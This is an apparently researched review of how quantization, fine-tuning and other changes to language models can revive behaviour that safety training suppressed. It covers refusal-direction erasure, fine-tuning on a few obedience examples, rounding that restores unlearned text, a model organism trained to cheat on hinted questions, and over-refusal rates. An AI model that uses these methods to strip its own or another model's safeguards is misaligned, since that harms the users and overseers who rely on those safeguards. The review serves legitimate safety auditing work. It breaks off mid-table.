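# Which later changes to a language model bring back behaviour that safety fine-tuning suppressed

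## What does safety fine-tuning change, and what counts as a behaviour coming back?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, stop behaving in unwanted ways or lose dangerous knowledge. Developers and people who download the models then keep changing them by rounding the weights to save memory, deleting parts, blending several models into one, or training further on new data. Some of these changes bring back behaviour that the safety training had suppressed, often unintentionally.

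### How a model learns to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, which runs a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts its weights so that it predicts each next token better. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for one fully open family of models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days, and everything after that took about nine.

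Those last days are post-training, and safety fine-tuning is the part of it that trains a model to refuse harmful requests or stop some other unwanted behaviour. Developers have three main methods. First, they can train the model to predict good responses to example prompts, which is how *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines supervised fine-tuning. For a harmful prompt, the good response is a refusal. Second, they can take two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and adjust the weights to make the better one more likely. Third, they can use reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and another model or a fixed rule rewards the good ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reinforcement learning teaches the company's models to reason before they answer, and that reasoning helps them follow its safety policies.

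*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a request for detailed instructions for breaking into someone's house. A pretrained model treats the request as text to continue, so it may produce the instructions, a string of similar questions, or something like a forum thread. The safety-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat opens with "I cannot fulfill your request" and adds a few sentences of explanation. Across 330 harmful instructions, the pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6%, and its safety-tuned version to 0%. For Gemma-7B, the rate was 85.4% before safety tuning and 2.1% after.

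Suppose someone compresses or retrains the safety-tuned model (the original) to produce a modified copy. The copy may refuse in the same words as before, open with a refusal and then give some of the instructions anyway, or answer in full in the tidy style of an assistant. If the change did a lot of damage, the copy may produce gibberish, which is not a refusal but contains no usable instructions.

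A copy that answers in full still differs from the pretrained model, because post-training makes a model helpful as well as safe, and the model can lose the safety but keep the helpfulness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version of the model, which exists during training and has no safeguards. A copy that has lost its refusals but kept its helpfulness is closer to that version, and so probably more useful to the burglar than the pretrained model.

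### Three kinds of suppressed behaviour

The best-studied behaviour that safety training suppresses is compliance with harmful requests. The model could write the answer, but training makes it decline. Training can also target specific knowledge, such as facts that would help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers call this unlearning. It aims to make the model unable to produce the facts at all, so a refusal is not enough.

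The third target is habits, which can arise by accident in training or be planted by researchers on purpose. A model with a planted habit is called a model organism, and researchers use it to test fixes. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, built one by training GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that a senior researcher had named it as the answer, the model followed the hint on 70.3% of the questions it otherwise got right. It already did so on 26.1% before this training, which shows that the habit also occurs by accident.

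Evidence about one of these targets may not apply to another. He et al. tried gradient ascent, a standard unlearning method that changes the weights to make unwanted text less likely, on their cheating model. The cheating rate was 44.7% after gradient ascent, compared with 5.9% after ordinary training on example answers. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, gradient ascent cut cheating to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly.

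*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless training text brought back supposedly forgotten facts mainly when its sentences were structured like the forgotten ones. Sharing a topic with them mattered much less. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that harmless training data can also weaken refusal, but this does not show that sentence structure is the cause there too.

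### Suppression, removal and revival

Suppression means that a model no longer shows a behaviour but keeps the internal machinery that produces it. Removal means that the machinery or the knowledge is gone. Researchers can distinguish the two by measuring how much data, training or tampering it takes to restore the behaviour. After removal, it takes about as much as teaching the behaviour to a model that never had it.

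A test can observe revival directly. A suppressed behaviour has revived if it appears more often in the modified model, or in a long context, than in the original model on a short prompt. Revival alone does not show how hard the suppressed behaviour is to bring back, because retraining a model on examples of cheating may restore an old behaviour or teach a new one. Telling the two apart takes further tests.

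The prevailing view is that safety fine-tuning mostly suppresses behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes it as often a behavioural "wrapper" around abilities that stay in place. The survey contrasts this with filtering the pretraining data so that the model never acquires the knowledge. It cites 6.9-billion-parameter models that were trained on filtered data and resisted 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on text related to biological threats.

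Studies of post-training in general tend to support the same conclusion. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six pretrained models with their post-trained versions, using simple classifiers called probes to read information from their internal states. Several pretrained models did badly when asked whether statements, some containing "not", were true, although a probe could recover the truth almost perfectly from every one. Post-training corrected the answers, so it mainly changed how information already in the model reached the answer. The weights responsible for the correction were in the middle layers, whereas the word "wrapper" might suggest a change confined to the model's last stages. These results concern judging statements and are not direct evidence about refusal.

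I would expect the real cases to fall between the two definitions, though.

Suppressed behaviour can fall anywhere on a scale from hidden to gone. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) separates three outcomes on this scale in neural networks: a small output, a readout that a later change can recover, and a weakened contribution inside the network. Safety training may change a model's outputs without fully changing what underlies them, but Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, treat this as a hypothesis that researchers have to test for each model and intervention.

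### Shallow alignment

Safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. This 2024 finding, known as shallow alignment, still shapes how researchers think about refusal. Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of pretrained and safety-tuned models at each position in a harmful answer, and found that they differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. They also took pretrained models without safety training and forced their replies to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. The forced opening had nearly the same effect as safety training, which suggests that a later change could undo that training by disturbing only the first few words.

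In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why safety fine-tuning mainly changes the opening of a reply. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, a pretrained model already continues it as one. If the model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the training signal at those positions is at most a constant times √(2ε). This is close to zero when ε is small, so the learning concentrates on the opening. The actual probabilities were nearer 0.5 than 1, so the proof describes an idealised case.

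Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and in *First Token Matters* (2026) that thinking tended to open with "Okay" or "Alright" even when the model went on to refuse. Whether the model will refuse may still be determined early. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a probe on the internal state at the first token of thinking in four open models. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal much better than the first word itself, which had almost no predictive value. The probe scored 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

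### The refusal direction

The second finding is that refusal depends largely on a single direction in those internal states. At every token a model computes a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged these points over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted the second average from the first to get the refusal direction, r. Erasing it means replacing each activation x with x − (r̂·x)r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length one. In 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, erasing the direction largely stopped refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Other abilities suffered little. A small edit to the weights has exactly the same effect as the erasure, so modifying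 a copy of a model for some other purpose could disturb the same direction by accident.

Later work suggests that more than a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026) reviews research from 2025 that found families of directions that can control refusal, and a separate direction for recognising harm that can stay active when refusal fails. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, but pushing a model along any of them increased refusals in much the same way. After they erased the safety direction, the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were, for example, incomplete or beyond its abilities. A modified copy of a model could likewise keep refusing impossible tasks after it has stopped refusing dangerous ones.

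### Counting refusals and harmful answers

Refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that it fulfils. Despite the word "attack", the requests need not involve any trick, although some authors, including Qi and colleagues, use the term only for tests that do. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a gibberish reply neither declines a request nor fulfils it. Arditi and colleagues scored them separately, searching replies for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and using a second model to judge whether the content was unsafe.

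In August 2025 OpenAI described training GPT-5 to give the permissible part of an answer when a request has both legitimate and harmful uses, and the GPT-6 Astra card reports a "safe completion rate" as its main measure. For models like these, a drop in refusals alone is weak evidence that the model has become less safe, because it may be giving safe partial answers instead.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports results for three models before and after safety training. The tests used 420 harmful prompts, some disguised, and 250 harmless prompts that look suspicious. Refusing a harmless prompt is called over-refusal.

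| Model | Measure | Pretrained | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASR | 65.5% | 34.3% | 1.2% |
| | Over-refusal | 6.0% | 59.6% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ASR | 72.1% | 31.0% | 0.0% |
| | Over-refusal | 0.4% | 36.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | ASR | 33.3% | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| | Over-refusal | 17.2% | 62.4% | 32.0% |

Preference training does better on attack success rate (ASR), but it also used a different set of prompts, which may explain part of the difference. The over-refusal rows matter for judging modified copies, because a copy that refuses less than its original may only have stopped refusing harmless prompts. Checking this requires testing the copy on both harmful and harmless prompts.

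The table also shows why percentages and percentage points should be kept separate. Example answers reduced Llama's ASR from 65.5% to 34.3%, a fall of 31.2 percentage points, or 48% of the starting value. When the starting ASR is near zero, a rise of a few points can be a very large percentage increase. If a modified copy of the preference-trained Llama had an ASR of 3.6%, its ASR would have tripled, but the rise would be only 2.4 points, from five prompts in 420 to fifteen. Both descriptions are true, but "tripled" sounds much worse. ASR also depends on the judge and on how many attempts the tester allows, as Ulurmak and Kurban point out, so a copy should be compared with its own original on the same test.

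### Why long contexts belong in the comparison

A long conversation or document changes a model's input but not its weights, so the behaviour can stop as soon as the user starts a new chat. If a model refuses a request in a short prompt but fulfils it deep inside a long one, no training has taken place in between. The model therefore already had the ability, unless the long text supplied it.

However, longer inputs usually differ in other ways too. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-tuned versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on harmful aims scattered in fragments through a long text. Both versions always responded safely when they only had to retrieve the request. When they had to piece the aim together, 18% of one version's responses and 45% of the other's were unsafe. This suggests that having to infer the aim caused the unsafe responses more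 than length did.

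## Do quantized copies refuse less than the originals?

Almost every widely used language model runs in quantized form, and hardly anyone repeats the safety tests on the quantized version, as Ferrara argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026). Some quantized copies refuse less than their originals, others refuse more, and many 4-bit copies barely change. The number of bits is a poor guide to which will happen.

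### How quantization works

A released model usually stores each weight in 16 bits, which allow 65,536 different values. To shrink a model to 4 bits per weight, the software splits the weights into small groups, often of 32 or 64, and chooses 16 permitted values for each group, the most that 4 bits can represent.

Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.30 to 0.45. Sixteen evenly spaced values across that range lie 0.05 apart, so a weight of 0.12 is rounded to 0.10, an error of −0.02. The file stores each weight as a number q from 0 to 15, which identifies one of the sixteen values. It also stores a scale s (here 0.05) and a starting point b (here −0.30) for the whole group. When the model runs, the software rebuilds each weight as s × q + b. Storing s and b at 16 bits each adds half a bit per weight in a group of 64, so a "4-bit" model of this kind uses 4.5 bits per weight. Groups of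 32 fit the weights more closely but use 5 bits per weight.

Round-to-nearest, the simplest method, rounds each weight independently. GPTQ and AWQ first run some sample text, called calibration data, through the model. GPTQ then rounds the weights one after another, adjusting the remaining weights to compensate for the errors so far. AWQ uses the sample text to find the weights that affect the output most, and rescales them to reduce their rounding error. Both methods are designed to preserve the model's outputs in general. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) points out that neither is designed to find the weights that matter to refusals.

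GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. It supports several levels of precision, with names such as Q8_0, Q5_K_M, Q4_K_M and Q2_K, where the digit is the approximate number of bits per weight. The K formats mix precisions within a model, and Q4_K_M averages about 4.85 bits per weight.

Two 4-bit copies of the same model can therefore contain quite different errors. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured these errors in two small models. Round-to-nearest changed a typical weight matrix by about 9% of its overall size. The paper then compared GPTQ's and AWQ's errors with round-to-nearest's, on a scale where 1 means that two errors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. GPTQ's error scored about 0.3, and AWQ's scored 0.04 in one model and 0.13 in the other.

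### Kadadekar's audit

The most alarming results come from *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026). Developers often assume that a quantized model is still safe if it still writes well. Kadadekar tested this assumption on 51 model-format pairs. These covered six models with one to eight billion parameters, each in up to seven GGUF precisions (including the 16-bit version), plus five AWQ and six GPTQ copies, all 4-bit.

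Kadadekar called a pair a "hidden danger" if its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points while its text quality rose or fell by no more than 2 points. The quality measure, BERTScore, compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer. Nine pairs met both conditions, and their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points. A tenth pair, Mistral-7B in Q2_K, narrowly failed the quality condition.

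| Model | Format | Change in text quality (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
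| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies appear in this table. The other four also refused less, but their text quality dropped too, so an ordinary quality check might have caught them.

The GGUF copies did much better, except at very low bit counts. When a judge model scored the replies, no Q5_K_M or Q4_K_M copy moved by more than 2.73 points from its baseline. The largest change was 8.2 points for Q3_K_S and 16.4 for Q2_K, compared with 56.8 for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. Q4_K_M uses less than one extra bit per weight compared with AWQ or GPTQ, so Kadadekar's results suggest that the method matters more than the bit count. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies and recommends reviewing even Q5_K_M copies model by model.

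The table may overstate the largest losses, because its refusal rates come from a search for stock phrases and some quantized copies refuse in unusual words. For the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, the phrase search showed a fall of 68 points, from 93.6% to 25.5%. Banterhearts, the project behind the audit, reports a fall of 44 points when a judge model reads the replies. The GPTQ copy of Phi-2 refused 3.2% of harmful requests by the phrase search and 41.9% by the judge. These are still very low refusal rates. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 labels, and using its labels did not change the category of any of the ten pairs.

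A bigger worry is that the copies ran in different programs, which may explain part of the gap between the formats. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) reports running the GGUF copies in Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ copies in Transformers. The quality scores also suggest that the software mattered. The GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B gained 27 points on a measure of word overlap with reference answers, and rounding the weights seems unlikely to improve a model that much. Banterhearts suggests that the copy scored better because it complied with harmful prompts where the original gave short refusals. But the quality tests used harmless tasks, such as summarising and writing code, so this explanation works only if the original refused some of those too. A difference in how the two programs present prompts to the model could both raise quality scores and lower refusals.

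The main conclusion holds despite these doubts, because a copy can pass a quality check even after losing many of its refusals. The audit is weaker evidence that AWQ and GPTQ are themselves dangerous.

### The 8-bit comparison and label churn

Kaya designed a more tightly controlled comparison to look for smaller effects. The study used three models of three to four billion parameters and gave each original and its quantized copies the same prompts. The models always chose the most likely next token, so the replies did not vary by chance.

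The first test gave the models 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already written, and a judge model decided whether the rest of the reply was harmful. Refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply, so any weakening of refusal should be easiest to see in this test. In the second test, the models wrote their whole replies to 400 jailbreak prompts, which use tricks such as role-play to get past a model's refusals.

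Kaya also tested 8-bit copies, which predict ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, to measure how much the results move when nothing important has changed. Without that baseline, a change after 4-bit rounding means little. In the first test, 8% of the 8-bit replies from Qwen2.5-3B matched the original's word for word, as did 35% from Llama-3.2-3B and 7% from Qwen3-4B. The judge's verdict changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts respectively. But the overall share of harmful replies moved by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero.

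Kaya calls this churn. Many individual answers flip between compliance and refusal, but the flips in each direction cancel out. At 4 bits the churn roughly doubled, to 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%. Most deployed models pick their words partly at random, which alone causes a similar amount of disagreement. Two random runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, and a run of the original disagreed with a run of the 4-bit copy on 19.4%. A single harmful answer that the original refused to give is therefore almost no evidence about quantization. The useful evidence is the change in the overall refusal rate, compared with the same change for an 8-bit copy.

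### Opposite shifts in two models

Two 4-bit copies changed more than churn could explain. When the opening of the reply was already written, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of prompts, up from 18.0% for the original. Kaya also labelled a sample of 800 replies by hand and estimated the rise at 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error of 6 to 33. The judge had missed many replies that had begun to comply when the 128-token limit cut them off.

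Quantizing Llama-3.2-3B to 4 bits had the opposite effect, reducing the share of jailbreak prompts it fulfilled from 45.0% to 34.8%. But the 4-bit copy also refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak more often, by 5.7 percentage points, so it was not safer in any useful sense. Neither model's results changed in the other test.

Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either, but a small effect remains possible. It complied 3.8 points more often with the jailbreaks, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and 3.8 points more often with a third set of harmful requests.

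### What makes the direction differ

One explanation for the opposite signs is that any change to the weights as large as the rounding error would push Qwen2.5-3B towards compliance and Llama-3.2-3B towards refusal. Kaya tested this by changing the original weights by the same amount in other patterns. If W is the original weights and E is the rounding error, the 4-bit copy is W + E. The mirrored copy, W − E, reverses the sign of every error. Shuffled copies swap the errors among the weights of a group, and random copies replace them with noise of the same overall size. Two more copies apply the real error at half and at twice its strength.

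| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful continuations (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks fulfilled (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Three shuffled errors | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three random errors | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

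The specific pattern of the errors, not just their size, determines which way a model moves. The shuffled and random errors, which were the same size as the real one, pushed in both directions and averaged close to zero, at +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. Reversing the real error reversed the estimated effect, and making it larger increased the effect roughly in proportion.

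The test used only six substitute errors per model, though. Neither mirrored result can be distinguished from zero by itself, although each differs clearly from the real copy's result. For Llama-3.2-3B, the three shuffled errors produce an average shift of −4.8 points, almost half the real shift, so the error's exact pattern may not explain the whole shift.

A quality check can easily miss such a shift. In Llama-3.2-3B, the half-strength error barely changed the model's predictions of ordinary text, but it already lowered the share of jailbreaks the model fulfilled by 5.8 points.

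The effect also varies among other real formats, because each introduces its own errors. AWQ made Qwen2.5-3B 4.8 points more compliant, close to the round-to-nearest result, but did not shift Llama-3.2-3B. GPTQ made Llama-3.2-3B 5.2 points less compliant. Q4_K_M shifted neither model, even though a round-to-nearest copy of Qwen2.5-3B with the same 5 bits per weight became 4.1 points more compliant. MXFP4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values, damaged Qwen2.5-3B's text predictions more than any other usable format, but made harmful continuations neither more nor less likely. Kaya found nothing that predicts which copies will shift, and recommends testing each one against its original.

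### Which answers flip

Churn is easier to understand in terms of margins, which measure how strongly a model favours one answer over another, such as refusing over complying. An answer flips when its margin crosses zero. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied margins in sixteen language models. As *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) summarises their result, a margin m becomes roughly c × m + b after quantization, with c usually below one. Multiplying by c moves every margin closer to zero but cannot flip an answer. The offset b and any noise the formula leaves out can flip answers, but mostly those whose margins were already close to zero.

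*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) treats the rounding error as pure noise of typical size σ. The chance that an answer with margin m flips is then Φ(−|m|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 16% for a margin of σ and about 2% for a margin of 2σ. In tests on reward models, which score other models' answers during training, between 89% and 100% of flips had margins below 2σ. The formula did worse on chat models acting as judges. For a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of verdicts would flip, but 37.6% did.

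In the same work, rounding Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its verdicts but moved its accuracy by only 0.07 points, because 94 verdicts flipped one way and 96 the other.

Restarting a model or switching to different software can also flip its answers. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measured these effects on 2,400 decisions by two models, of 9 and 27 billion parameters. Restarts and software changes altered at most 0.92% of decisions, while the 4-bit format Q4_K_M altered 5.79% in the smaller model and 3.50% in the larger. So 4-bit rounding flips answers that would otherwise have stayed the same, even where the flips cancel out.

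Margins also help explain why the choice of test prompts matters so much. *Sirius-Tiamat* examines a small decision model in which 4% of decisions on one family of test items had a margin below one, compared with 59% on public test sets. The same rounding flipped more decisions on the public sets. A refusal test full of borderline requests should likewise show more flips than a test of blatantly harmful ones.

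### The refusal direction survives

Quantization does not seem to damage the refusal direction, although such damage would be an obvious explanation for a loss of refusals. Kadadekar compared the direction in the AWQ and GPTQ copies with the direction in the originals and found a similarity above 0.97 in every copy, where 1 means identical, including the copies that had lost most of their refusals. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), whom Kaya cites, found a similarity above 0.99 after 8-bit and AWQ quantization.

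A model's internal state can move along the refusal direction even if the direction itself stays the same. Kaya measured this movement just before each reply began. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B had moved away from refusal and the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B had moved slightly towards it, consistent with their behaviour. But movement and behaviour did not always agree, so measuring the movement cannot replace reading the replies. The MXFP4 copy of Qwen2.5-3B had moved nearly as far as the round-to-nearest copy without complying more often. The round-to-nearest copy also moved further on the jailbreak prompts, where its behaviour did not change, than in the test where it did.

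Quantization also mostly preserves a model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) looked for danger-related words in the internal states of six models of up to nine billion parameters. In the four models with unaltered safety training, these words separated harmful requests from harmless ones with a score of 0.90 to 0.98 at full precision, where 0.5 is guessing. At 4 bits, the score fell by 0.04 in Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the four, and by less than 0.01 in the others. The share of harmful answers stayed at 2.2% for Gemma-2-9B and 4.8% for Qwen3-4B, and fell slightly for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B.

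### When quantization includes training

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, report much larger losses, which seem to depend heavily on the data that the quantization method uses. Their main model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, had an ASR of 0.3% before quantization. They applied three methods, each with one of three tiny datasets: ten harmless conversations, ten examples that contain no harmful requests but teach the model to obey, or ten harmful requests with harmful answers. Each cell gives the ASR at 4 bits, then at 8 bits.

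| Method | Harmless data | Obedience data | Harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5% / 17.1% | 75.5% / 73.3% | 77.4% / 75.3% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% / 15.1% | 82.9% / 76.1% | 71.2% / 65.4% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% / 41.7% | 83.4% / 76.7% | 85.3% / 83.2% |

All three methods also fine-tune the model on these examples, which GPTQ and AWQ do not do with their calibration text. Some of the harmful behaviour learned from harmful answers is therefore new, so the right-hand columns overstate the effect of rounding. Rounding to 8 bits left the rates in Kaya's study in place, but here the 8-bit copies did almost as badly as the 4-bit ones, even with harmless data, so most of the loss probably comes from the fine-tuning.

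AWQ involves no such training, but its figures also need careful reading. Chen and colleagues report that 4-bit AWQ raised the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 25.1% to 42.4%, or about 17 points, when both models ran with altered settings for random word choice. Those settings are themselves a known way of getting past refusals, so the 42.4% is not comparable with the 0.3% measured for the original without them. Across six such settings, 4-bit AWQ added between 4.5 and 17.3 points for Llama-2-7B-Chat and between 5.7 and 7.5 for Gemma-7B. The 8-bit copies again did nearly as badly, which is hard to explain given the small effect of 8-bit rounding elsewhere.

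*Q-resafe* also describes a repair method of the same name. Chen and colleagues had the original and the quantized copy answer the same prompts, then trained the copy to prefer the original's answers, changing only the weights that mattered most to safety. Updating the top 60% of weights cut the attack success rate on a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 42.2% to 1.8%, in just over an hour of computing time. Updating only the top 20% left it at 13.9%.

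### Why audits disagree

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached almost the opposite conclusion to Kadadekar's. They tested nine models at 16 bits, in 8-bit GPTQ and in 4-bit AWQ, and collected about 322,000 replies. In seven of the nine, the attack success rate at 4 bits was the same as the original's or lower. SmolLM3-3B showed the clearest loss of safety, with its attack success rate rising from 18.5% to 36.0%. It also had the weakest safety at full precision, so part of the disagreement may depend on which models an audit includes. Kaya reports that Park, Kim and Lee (2026) also found that failures in 2-bit GGUF copies were concentrated in the smallest models.

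Some quantized copies are broken. Kaya had to discard a GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B that could no longer predict ordinary text. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), Gemma-7B gave invalid replies 99.8% of the time after quantization with SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method. Searching the replies for refusal phrases could make this look like a total loss of safety.

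Prompts and settings can change the result for the same model and method. Chen and colleagues found that 4-bit AWQ made Gemma-7B less safe under all six of their sampling settings. In the Critical Weight Protection experiments, which used a different set of harmful English prompts, AWQ slightly reduced Gemma-7B's unsafe replies, from 6.9% to 6.2%, and increased Llama-3.1-8B's from 16.0% to 17.5%. Both changes are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Prasad and Pal also found that, for vulnerable models at the highest randomness setting, the verdict was unstable on up to 53% of prompts, even where the average attack success rate had changed little.

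The measured change also depends on how replies are scored. In Kaya's main result on Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies rose by 6.2 points according to the judge model, 11.0 according to a second safety classifier and 19.4 according to human labels. All three show an increase, but an audit with a cut-off of 10 points would pass the copy under the judge model's scores and fail it under the other two. Absolute rates can differ even more. Banterhearts reports that one Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B refused 22% of the time when scored by phrase search and 93% when scored by a judge model.

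The better-controlled results suggest that ordinary 4-bit quantization usually raises or lowers refusal rates by a few points, and occasionally by 10 or more. Only testing a particular copy will reveal these larger shifts. Drops in refusal become more common below 4 bits. Kadadekar's audit found drops of 50 points or more, which I would treat as warnings about those particular copies until someone repeats the tests with the original and the copy running in the same software.

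### Larger models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models. Kaya's models have at most four billion parameters, Kadadekar's have fewer than eight billion, and Prosvirnin and colleagues' have at most nine billion. Kadadekar warns against applying the audit to models of 13 or 70 billion parameters, or to the most advanced systems, without testing them.

Most of the work on larger models does not measure refusal. Ferrara tested quantized models of 27 and 31 billion parameters for social bias. The 27-billion-parameter model in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* makes decisions and does not chat. Quantizing to Q4_K_M changed fewer of its decisions than of the 9-billion-parameter model's, but another 4-bit format changed about the same share for both, 5.67% for the larger model and 5.79% for the smaller.

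*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* measures refusals in eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters after rounding the cache rather than the weights. The cache holds numbers that a model stores about the text so far to avoid recomputing them. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while a standard measure of its text predictions worsened by only 3%. The bit width at which refusals began to collapse differed by four bits between model families, and no single setting was safe for all of them. Rounding the cache is different from rounding the weights, but these results give no reason to assume without testing that a large model's refusals will survive compression.

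## When does rounding undo the training itself?

Quantization can almost completely cancel a piece of training if that training moved the weights by much less than the gap between neighbouring values in the quantized format. Most of the trained weights then round to the same values as the untrained ones, so the 4-bit copy behaves much like the model did before that training. The clearest cases come from unlearning, where some 4-bit copies can again produce most of the text that the model was trained to forget.

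### The rounding step

Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.075 to 0.075. At 4 bits the sixteen permitted values lie 0.01 apart, and this gap is the rounding step. If training raises a weight by 0.001, from 0.042 to 0.043, both numbers round to 0.045, so the weight is the same in the 4-bit copy as it was before training. A weight raised from 0.0395 to 0.0405 does change, because it crosses 0.04, the boundary between rounding to 0.035 and rounding to 0.045. Only weights that start less than 0.001 below a boundary will cross it. If the weights are spread evenly between the permitted values, that is one weight in ten.

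If training changes a weight by d, and d is smaller than the step Δ between permitted values, the rounded weight changes with probability d/Δ. At 8 bits there are 256 permitted values and the step is about 0.0006. A change of 0.001 is larger than the step, so it always changes the rounded weight.

Counting the weights that stay the same can be misleading, though, because the average change across all the weights is still 0.001. The one weight in ten that crosses a boundary moves by a full 0.01, ten times as far as training moved it. Rounding has turned a small, even change into a few large jumps in fairly arbitrary places, and a larger step makes the result noisier. A behaviour that depends on many weights moving together might survive this, but one that depends on their exact pattern probably would not.

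### How much "forgotten" text comes back

Unlearning is especially vulnerable to rounding because it changes the weights so little. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. Three standard unlearning benchmarks use rates of 0.00001 or less, while Llama-3-8B's developers trained it with a peak rate of 0.0003. Many unlearning methods also train the model on text it should remember, which further discourages large changes.

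Zhang and colleagues tested six methods for making a model forget text, using two models of seven billion parameters. One model had to forget a set of BBC news articles, and the other the Harry Potter novels. Three methods use gradient ascent, and three use negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the unwanted text as a rejected answer in preference training. The researchers used each approach alone, with extra training on text to keep, or with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on that text.

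The table shows how closely each model's continuation of a forgotten passage matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each cell lists the scores at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

| Model | News articles | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 / 40.8 / 34.2 | 99.8 / 99.0 / 85.3 |
| Never trained on the forgotten text | 20.8 / – / 18.5 | 14.3 / – / 13.6 |
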